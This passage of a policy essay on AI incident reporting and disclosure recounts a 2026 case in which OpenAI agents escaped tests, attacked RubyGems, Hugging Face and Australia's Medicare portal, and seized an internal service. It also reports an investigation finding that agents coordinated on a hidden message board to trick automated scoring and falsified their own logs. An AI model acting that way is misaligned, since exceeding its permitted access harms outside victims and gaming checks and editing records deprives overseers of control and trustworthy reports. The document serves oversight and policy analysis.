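OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time. It concedes that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had the records and some of its employees had seen the behaviour, but nobody with the power to stop the tests recognised it as a serious failure.

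A duty to report near misses might have helped here indirectly. Someone would have had to describe the 5 July event to readers outside the company, and might have noticed while writing that two days of repairs and a restart was a strange response to agents taking over an internal service. It is equally possible that the report would have described the event as a software fault. OpenAI reported the underlying fault on 6 July to JFrog, which makes the software. It had an established practice of telling vendors about weaknesses in their products, but no comparable practice for weaknesses in its control of its own agents.

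### Whether news of RubyGems could have changed July

The large wave of RubyGems uploads came two months before the Hugging Face break-in. No document shows whether July would have gone differently if everyone had known in May that OpenAI's agents were responsible for the uploads, so what follows is inference from the published record.

The best reason to think so is that the training might have gone differently. The main model behind the July break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI says the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July had trained while agents had both an unintended message board and unintended internet access. If the company had caught its agents misusing an outside service in May, it might have closed off the internet access and changed or restarted the training. The model could then have had less experience, by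 July, of getting around its limits alongside other agents.

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident also suggests that an incident with an outside victim gets more attention than an internal alert. On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the incident, OpenAI blocked the test in question and cut back the research systems' internet connections. Over the following days it shut down work on the whole family of models involved. It had taken none of these steps after the warnings in May and June. An attack that forced RubyGems to turn away new users for four days would have been much harder to treat as a quirk of one experiment.

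Hugging Face and other platforms that let anyone upload files might also have benefited, since their security teams could have watched for large numbers of odd uploads from AI agents. This is the weakest part of the case, because the agents used different methods in July and a general warning that agents might misuse a platform wouldn't have told Hugging Face which weakness to fix.

However, OpenAI had fresher and more alarming evidence on 5 July than RubyGems would have given it in May, and it still restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI drew the wrong conclusion when agents seized control of its own service, so it might also have misjudged the RubyGems uploads in May and described them as it did in September, as agents doing benign tasks.

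Early attribution would probably have made the July break-in less likely, mainly by changing what OpenAI did. But OpenAI had to know its agents were involved. If it hadn't linked them to RubyGems itself, someone else might have pointed out the link, because the clues were public from 8 May, when the first package with "oai" in its name appeared. If RubyGems or one of the security companies had taken that name to OpenAI and received a serious answer, OpenAI's engineers would have known four months earlier what to search for in their records. That would also have been before 19 June, when another of the company's agents entered the Medicare portal.

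### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the investigation. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and one Redwood employee, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer their questions about the data and then to give them a more complete set of records. METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments and analysis.

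The investigators received the contents of the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found the board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scoring of their test worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

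The late detection looks worse given how quickly agents became involved. Fifty agents had joined the board within a few hours of its first message, and by the afternoon of 11 July most of the agents then using the board had taken part in the attack. No one at OpenAI connected this activity with Hugging Face for another nine days.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they assessed. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but it matters for incident reporting because every date and count in a developer's report depends on logs. Until now, people could generally assume that the software under investigation wasn't editing those logs. If an agent has altered them, a company could report everything they contain and still leave something out.

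The three people had too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis. They describe these agents as often unreliable. They also note that their data missed a small share of the relevant activity.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the earlier misbehaviour during training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Nearly all the transcripts the investigators reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI also excluded its response to the incident and its plans for preventing another. The investigators therefore had good evidence of what the agents did but almost none of what the staff did, including why responders let the test continue on 27 June. Outsiders still have to rely mostly on OpenAI to judge whether it could have noticed sooner.

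The company could also remove any non-public information from the published version. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed thirty of them in the public report and withheld some quantities. The investigators paraphrased some of the other passages. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted in its report.

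Carson objects that OpenAI controlled these terms, and nothing in the arrangement would stop the next company from declining. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent and praises OpenAI for answering questions and sharing more data when asked. Both can be right, since the investigators got more access than they had first arranged, but only because OpenAI was willing to give it.

METR is unusually candid about how this affected its own work. In a footnote, it says that it needs good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It admits that these concerns influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back. METR's admission is a stronger argument for the critics than any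 particular redaction, because readers cannot detect softened wording the way they can see a redaction.

### What the companies disclosed unasked

A good deal of the record also supports the defenders of voluntary reporting. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have noticed the Medicare break-in. OpenAI found it by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It began that search after the Hugging Face incident, without an order from any regulator. The company told Australia late and through a poor channel, but Australia might never have known about the break-in if OpenAI hadn't looked.

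The published accounts of the Hugging Face break-in are also long and detailed. Hugging Face released its own technical analysis on 29 July. OpenAI described the agents' message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, then published a technical report of more than 35 pages, including a timeline accurate to the minute and an embarrassing list of missed warnings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that OpenAI's report is less technical than Hugging Face's analysis and omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. Those complaints are fair, but a company that only wanted to limit its legal exposure would have published far less.

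Anthropic's disclosures are harder for the critics to explain. No victim or newspaper had forced the company to disclose, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, when bad news is especially damaging. One explanation is that OpenAI's announcement on 21 July had made it look worse for other developers to say nothing. Once people knew that agents could escape from tests, they could reasonably ask every developer whether it had happened there too. Anthropic's first disclosure came nine days after the announcement. This is roughly how unravelling should work, with one company's disclosure putting pressure on the next.

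If so, the pressure was uneven. Google apparently knew about its case around the same time and kept it from the public until a reporter called. Anthropic had described similar failures by then, so rivals may have lost little from Google's silence. But customers comparing the two companies in August would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which had the cleaner record. The comparison also leaves out any cases that never became public.

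Australia's reaction suggests that companies may overestimate how much disclosure would hurt them. Much of the anger was about the delay. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that, after the apology, Albanese called OpenAI "very constructive" in its dealings with the government since the breach became public. If OpenAI had disclosed the breach by email in mid-August, it would still have faced bad headlines, but probably not about having known for a month.

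Neely defends voluntary reporting by citing the accounts Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs published in November of a failed test in which agents attacked Epoch's website. Epoch had little to lose by publishing, since it was the target and doesn't sell AI models. Trajectory Labs had more to lose, because a testing firm depends on customers trusting it to keep its tests under control. Its decision to publish is better evidence that voluntary disclosure can work when the news is bad for the company reporting it.

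## Flaw reports from outsiders, in software and in AI

AI developers mostly copied the software industry's channels for flaw reports from outsiders. Academics, security firms and hobbyists find many of the flaws in software they did not help make. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, can warn the company that makes the software or warn the public. The company may ignore a private warning, but a public warning tells attackers about the flaw before anyone has fixed it.

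### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise between private and public warnings. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the company that makes the software. If the flaw affects several vendors, or the vendor doesn't answer, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report on.
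2. The vendor reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The finder keeps quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor writes a patch, an update that removes the flaw.
4. The vendor releases the patch.
5. The finder or the vendor publishes the details, so that customers know they need to update and other engineers can avoid the same mistake. If the embargo runs out before the patch is ready, the finder may publish anyway.

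The threat to publish gives finders some power over companies that owe them nothing. Suppose a vendor could write a patch in 20 days by taking engineers off a new product, or in 100 days without reassigning anyone. If the finder will never publish, the vendor loses little by taking 100 days. If the finder will publish on day 45, taking 100 days leaves customers exposed for 55 days to attackers who know about the flaw, and the customers will know that the vendor is to blame. In the decision rule for companies, the deadline raises *p*, the chance that the news comes out anyway, to almost 1, even without a regulator.

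A deadline can also be too short. With a 10-day deadline, even a vendor that hurried would leave its customers exposed for another 10 days after it, and might release a poor patch. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a planner who acts in the public interest and decides how long to protect the vendor from publication of the flaw.

Bug bounties are payments to outsiders who report flaws. A company lists the systems and kinds of flaws it will pay for, and pays more for serious flaws. Many companies receive the reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Bounties attract people who would otherwise have looked elsewhere or sold what they found. But they also let the company influence what finders look for, because finders tend to look for flaws that pay. A company can also weaken the threat of publication by paying only those who stay silent until it agrees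 to publication.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how publishing a flaw affects the time vendors take to release a patch. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that listed vulnerabilities. It estimated that disclosure makes vendors 137% more likely to patch and that immediate disclosure brings the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled.

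These figures measure the effect of publishing a flaw, which differs from the effect of threatening to publish it. If a vendor rushes out a patch on day 44 of a 45-day embargo, the records show a quick patch for a private report, even though the deadline may have prompted it. Comparing published flaws with unpublished ones could therefore understate how much finders gain from being able to publish.

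The result itself is also in some doubt. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalysed the study's data, which cover 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch published flaws than private ones. The post suggests this is because finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors fix those first. After allowing for severity and other differences, it concludes that patches take 35% longer when disclosure is private, or 63% longer in a revised model.

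However, the post seems to misread its first model, which estimates how fast patches arrive. In such a model, a positive effect for private reports means that their patches come sooner, not later. On this reading, the average result agrees with the raw data, but for a flaw of average severity, private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002 and slower ones in 2003. The post rates the model's quality as very poor. Publication probably speeds up patches, but the 29-day estimate is old and shaky.

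### Europe's 24-hour duty

Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell products with digital elements in the EU to report any "actively exploited" vulnerability in them. This means a vulnerability that reliable evidence shows a malicious actor has used on a system without the owner's permission (Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026). Companies must also report severe security incidents that affect their products. *CRA reporting requirement from September 2026* (Friedrich) puts the maximum fine at 15 million euros.

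According to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026), the company sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report follows within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available or, for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

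According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the company's early warning need only indicate that it has a reportable event and name the countries where the product is available. The company doesn't have to tell the public, though it must inform affected users according to the risk they face. A rule like this would have removed OpenAI's excuse for its delay in telling Australia about the Medicare break-in.

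In 2023, when the Cyber Resilience Act was still a draft, the digital rights group EFF and 56 security experts objected in an open letter, warning that wider knowledge of unpatched flaws makes attacks more likely and that governments might use the flaws themselves. A separate letter, EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), pointed out that few companies can fix a flaw within 24 hours. Dozens of government agencies could therefore end up holding up-to-date lists of software with unpatched flaws.

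The EU kept the 24-hour deadline, but the law lets the national team that first receives a report delay passing it to its counterparts on security grounds. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025. In exceptional circumstances, a company can also limit what ENISA sees at first. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws also reduces the risk from leaks, because at least one attacker already knows about each flaw. But if that attacker is a single spy agency with a few targets, a leak from a government database could still increase the number of attacks from a handful to thousands.

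It is too early to judge how well companies comply. Brombach noted on 3 September that the reporting platform was still unavailable, and it opened on the day the duty began. Markovic reports that companies have to type each notification into a web form because the platform's first version can't accept submissions from their software. A company that picks the wrong country's team may have to file again. The platform accepts only mandatory reports for now, but ENISA plans to accept voluntary ones, including near misses, in a later phase.

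### China's 48-hour rule

China's rule covers many more flaws. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to report vulnerabilities in their products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), this applies whether or not anyone has exploited the flaw. Researchers may not publish details before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and may not publish code that shows how to exploit the flaw. They therefore lose most of their power to pressure a slow vendor, and the state learns of flaws before vendors have fixed them.

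Cary and Del Rosso trace how a company's report could reach a potential attacker in a few steps. The ministry must share reports with the police ministry and with the national computer emergency team, which runs its own database. That database's partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency) and a military contractor linked to the hacking of Anthem, an American health insurer.

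It is harder to show that attackers have used flaws that companies reported under the rule. Citing a Microsoft report, The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) judged that the fears had probably come true. Microsoft had seen hacking groups in China use more zero-days, flaws that the vendor hasn't yet had a chance to fix, and considered the new rule a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. However, older evidence indicates that the state was willing to use such reports. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the intelligence ministry was holding back critical flaws from a database it ran, for use in attacks. The US congressional commission USCC also concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the ministry exploits vulnerabilities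 submitted to the government.

China has enforced the rule against at least one large company. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a vulnerability in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

The rule also seems to have damaged voluntary sharing. The national emergency team's database, which relied on voluntary reports, published fewer vulnerabilities after the rule took effect, and in 2022 it almost stopped publishing those in industrial control systems. Cary and Del Rosso think this is probably because the team was waiting for patches. Foreign companies have also become more cautious. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited the early warnings it gives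 to security firms in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government. Microsoft made the change after investigating whether a leak from the warning programme had led to a wave of attacks on its SharePoint software.

A mandate for AI flaws could run into the same trouble, since a good report of a trick that defeats a model's safeguards also explains how to use the trick. A regulator could reduce the risk by first asking only what failed and who might be in danger, then collecting the exact method later or leaving it with the developer. This would give the regulator less information, but it would also limit what a thief or a spy agency could gain from the reports.

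### What the AI channels accept

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by 11 organisations (OpenAI has two). Four of the systems belong to AI developers, and most of the rest come from security bodies and public databases. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI companies and 14 at universities. Some security researchers tested early versions of a new reporting form by using it to file real flaws they had found.

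Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organisations. All three counts match the survey's comparison table.

The forms range from seven fields, for reports to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, to 53, for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A long form discourages people from reporting, but a short one can leave the recipient unable to reproduce the flaw. A form's length isn't a good guide to its usefulness. Developers told the team that they need to know the model's version and how the finder reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the finder to volunteer these details. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published the flaw or plans to soon, so the other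 recipients may not know how urgent a report is.

The developers' four systems compare as follows in the survey:

| Channel | Accepts | Anonymous reports | Public disclosure | Required fields | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google (AI vulnerability programme) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | Yes | 4 | 7 |
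| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | No | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |

Each channel covers only the company's own systems, and three of the four accept only vulnerabilities. Google divides prompt attacks, which are inputs written to make a model misbehave, into four categories and accepts three of them in its vulnerability programme. It sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI's two channels can overlap, leaving the finder to guess which to use. Companies can change these terms at any time, so some details may have changed since the survey.

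The division between security and content works badly for AI. If a researcher discovers a phrase that makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon, the phrase bypasses a safeguard, which is a security problem, but the result is harmful content. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to did not know which channel to use, and many did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Some post their tricks on social media instead, so the developer learns of them at the same time as the public.

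The last steps of coordinated disclosure don't fit AI well either. A software patch can often remove a flaw completely, but a model trained to refuse one harmful request may still accept a reworded version. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open research question how to tell whether a vulnerability extends beyond the reported case. If no one can tell when the developer has fixed a flaw, an embargo that lasts until the fix could last indefinitely. A publication date set in advance therefore matters more for AI than for ordinary software, even though the finder may have to publish while a version of the attack still works.

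### One flaw in several models

Researchers repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report a flaw that affected several developers' models. Often they had to report it in several places, using different forms. In software, CERT/CC can contact all the affected vendors at once. CERT/CC and similar bodies have started to handle AI vulnerabilities, but Longpre and colleagues found that the AI field makes little use of these bodies.

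The survey's table lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme as having sharing and coordination, which seems to contradict the lack of evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Most likely, the programmes have some arrangement for coordination but seldom use it to warn rivals. Longpre and colleagues suspect that competitive incentives are the reason, which would make this a case of free-riding. Lawyers' caution about passing on an outsider's report could also discourage sharing.

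Filling in forms is probably not the main obstacle. A finder who reports one flaw to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through their vulnerability programmes has to fill in only 17 or 18 required fields in total. It must take much longer to find the right channels, work out whether each company will accept the report, and answer three sets of follow-up questions.

Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, to shorten this work. The finder fills in one form, which has up to 30 fields but requires only six, and chooses who should receive the report. The tool then sends it in a standard machine-readable format to the chosen developers, security agencies and databases. It keeps no copy by default, which makes it a less attractive target for thieves than a central store of unfixed flaws. Several organisations have agreed to connect to it. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured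 whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it cannot make a company act on a report.

### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack generally has to ask it for that help, which may break the developer's terms of use. The researcher can look like an attacker to the developer, which may close the researcher's account. The researcher may also worry about a lawsuit. Longpre and Appel's proposed safe harbour would reduce these risks, and Longpre and colleagues call such protection "essential" in the FLARE-AI paper.

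The hard part is deciding who qualifies. If the developer decides afterwards, a researcher with an embarrassing finding can't rely on the promise. If anyone can qualify by claiming to be a researcher, attackers will say so too. Clear conditions would help, such as reporting the flaw promptly, leaving other people's data alone and respecting an embargo of fixed length. An independent body could settle disputed cases, so that the developer would not be judging someone who reported a flaw in its own product.

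A developer's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, or another company whose systems the researcher entered along the way. Keeping evidence can also be a legal risk. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one to prove the flaw may be committing a crime. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only the AI Incident Database's is marked as giving guidance on such material, though Google directs people to a separate channel for illegal content.

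Anonymity protects researchers without requiring a promise from anyone, but makes it harder for the developer to ask questions or pay a bounty. A researcher who tested with a personal account may also be easy to identify from the developer's logs. Anonymity therefore works better as an addition to safe harbour than as a replacement.

### What outsiders can't find

Outsiders are well placed to find flaws that anyone with an account can trigger. They can discover that certain requests get past a model's safeguards, that hidden instructions on a web page can hijack an agent, or that a chatbot reveals private data. They also use models in languages, jobs and situations that the developer did not think to test.

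But outsiders can test only the models they can use. No bounty could have led anyone outside OpenAI to examine the internal research model behind most of the July break-in at Hugging Face. If developers keep their strongest models in-house for longer, more of the important failures will involve models that outsiders can't test.

Outsiders may still notice when such a model reaches their own systems, as RubyGems did in May. Even if RubyGems had suspected OpenAI, it isn't obvious where it could have sent a warning. OpenAI has two channels in the survey, one for vulnerabilities in its own systems and one for unsafe content. Neither seems designed for reports that its agents may be attacking someone else. OpenAI had a similar problem when it wrote to Services Australia at an address meant for tips from the public. Developers could cheaply fix their side of the problem by publishing a contact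 for reports of suspected agent activity and having someone on duty to check those reports against the company's logs.

Even with a good form, the victim would have only part of the evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, recommend that a security report on an agent cover its memory, the tools it used, how independently it could act and the sequence of steps that led to the incident. A victim can usually see only the steps that involved its own computers. The developer may struggle too, because an agent picks up tools and data as it works, and the conditions that caused an incident may never have existed in testing. Hugging Face and OpenAI understood what had happened in July only after comparing their findings.

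The Cyber Resilience Act would do little to reveal failures inside a developer. Brombach notes that problems confined to development or internal systems matter under the law only if they could compromise products already in use. On 5 July, OpenAI's agents exploited a fault in JFrog's software to seize control of one of OpenAI's internal services. If the same thing happened in Europe today, JFrog, as the software's maker, might have to report the exploited fault if an agent nobody told to attack counts as a "malicious actor". But JFrog could describe the fault fully without explaining why OpenAI's agents had looked for it.

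## What AI companies promised to disclose and what they published

Some developers have promised to publish or share information about the safety of their models. Outsiders can check such a promise more easily than a promise to report failures, because they can look for a promised safety report but are unlikely to look for an incident they have never heard of.

### The 2023 White House commitments

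In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about generative AI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to protect model weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), to reward outsiders who find weaknesses, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

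None of the eight commitments was a promise to report incidents. The closest was a commitment to "work toward information sharing" with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. A company could plausibly have claimed to keep that commitment without telling anyone that its agents had broken into a website.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the White House's own wording, and looked for evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each item independently and agreed 76% of the time. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to satisfy a commitment to "protecting children".

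The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average is somewhat inflated because companies that don't make AI-generated audio or images automatically passed the four items on watermarks and similar labels for that content. Without those items, the average is about 47%.

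The items closest to safety reporting had very different results:

| Item | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share non-public information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |

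All 16 companies told the public what their models could do, which also promotes their products, but fewer than a third published safety evaluations. All 16 received credit for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing with government, because they signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

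The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they score the software company Palantir at 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Either way, at least ten companies scored zero. The next lowest average, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company might guard its model weights well and have good reasons for not describing how. But the scoring was lenient in other ways, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, and they did not use leaks or press reports that might have contradicted a company's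 account.

The study therefore shows that an outsider could confirm about half of the promises, but not how many the companies kept. The companies' own claims don't settle this either. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond publication. Salesforce cited its bug bounty without saying whether it covered AI systems.

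### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers build other products on. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. Many indicators, such as those on energy use and training cost, have little to do with safety.

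In the newest edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, report that the average score fell sharply after rising the year before. However, the method changed each time:

| Edition | Companies scored | Indicators | Source of information | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' own search | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
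| 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Reports from 7 companies, researchers' search for 6 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from asking companies to fill in a report. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. In 2025 the researchers made some indicators stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing a model's abilities in very broad terms, such as "text generation", but to earn the point now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

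The new criteria probably explain part of the 17-point fall, but nobody can say how much without scoring the 2025 disclosures against the old indicators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* includes the same caution but reports that individual companies have become less transparent. Meta's score, for example, fell from 60 to 31.

Two findings don't depend on the new criteria. First, the number of companies willing to submit a report fell from 14 to 7, even though the researchers contacted more companies than before. Second, some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed earlier. In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. Transparency therefore declined in some respects, though the drop in the average makes the size of the decline look more certain than it is.

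Of the companies that declined to take part, one said it wasn't an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency didn't suit a company selling to businesses, and a third said its staff were too busy. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and they received no score. If unravelling worked well here, customers would treat a missing score as a very bad one, and companies would be keener to take part.

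The assessed companies' scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM disclosed nearly everything the researchers asked about, so commercial secrecy can't fully explain why others disclosed so little. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but see little to gain from reaching the top.

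### Models released without safety results

One indicator in the index is whether a company tested a model's risks before release and published the results when it released the model. Only four of the 13 companies did both: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Twelve published evaluations of what their models could do.

Three of the companies that failed this test had signed the White House commitments: Google (Gemini 2.5), Meta (Llama 4) and Amazon (Nova Premier). Yet Wang and colleagues had credited all three with reporting safety evaluations by the end of 2024. The companies may have disclosed less about these newer models, or they may have failed because their results came too late or lacked detail.

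Late results are less useful because customers may already have built products on the model before they learn about its risks. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these results help sell the model, while publishing risk results could expose the companies to lawsuits. In the decision rule for reporting, a capability result has a high *b* and a low *c*, and a risk result has the reverse.

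Outsiders also can't always check the results that companies publish. Only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluations.

### What each developer says about incidents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) looks more directly at incident reporting. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, before the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. It found the following:

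| Company | Notifying governments | Public reports on misuse of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Written procedure for identifying incidents and reporting them by legal deadlines | Three listed, all from 2025 |
| OpenAI | No written requirement to notify any outside body | Nine listed since February 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model reaches a dangerous capability level and poses a serious, uncontrolled public risk | One listed, from January 2025 |
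| Meta | Will give authorities summaries of risks from internal use "as appropriate" | None listed, but it would update a safety report after a major incident |
| xAI | Nothing found | None listed |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | No company commitment listed, but Chinese rules require reports about unlawful content | None listed |
| Mistral | Nothing found | Nothing found |

OpenAI's entry draws on the company's own survey answers. An OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal sixteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence. The missing rule may help explain why OpenAI was so slow to tell Australia.

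Anthropic's procedure seems to result more from legislation than from voluntary promises. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American companies it examined. By the next edition of the institute's report, Anthropic had one, which referred to its duties under California law and the EU AI Act. Google's and Meta's commitments leave them much more room to decide what to share and when.

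OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about misuse, including how criminals, government-backed hackers and propagandists used their models and what the companies did to stop them. The reports are valuable, but they mostly concern other people's wrongdoing, and catching wrongdoers makes the company look vigilant. A report that the company's own agent broke into a government website has no such advantage. We would expect this pattern if unravelling stopped early.

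The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also runs a private information exchange. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 the forum said members had done so, but didn't say which companies had shared what. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether some members are receiving information without sharing their own.

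The institute's letter grades for information sharing deserve less weight than this evidence, because they also reflect things like whether a company answered the institute's own survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and the other six companies a D+ or lower.

A company can also withdraw a promise when it becomes burdensome. A Future of Life Institute report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the report suggests that the companies' voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have built a lasting replacement. These promises were about pausing rather than disclosure, but companies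 can withdraw a voluntary promise to disclose in the same way.

### The case for promises

Defenders of voluntary promises can point out that some developers have published far more than any law required at the time. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had published enough to pass 25 of the 30 White House items, and Anthropic had passed 24. Anthropic also maintains a web page listing its commitments and what it has done about each. Voluntary promises let companies try different methods before governments settle on one, so legislators can see which disclosures are practical.

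It is hard to tell what the promises themselves achieved. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies might have published much of the same material without promising to.

There is better evidence that specific questions from outsiders lead to disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that eight of 13 companies described how they protected their model weights, and that some published this because the index asked for it. The researchers had to ask a clear question, check the answer, and publish a score. The White House commitments had no comparable system for checking progress. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success, fit each company's role, and require regular public evidence.

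### The September 2026 accord

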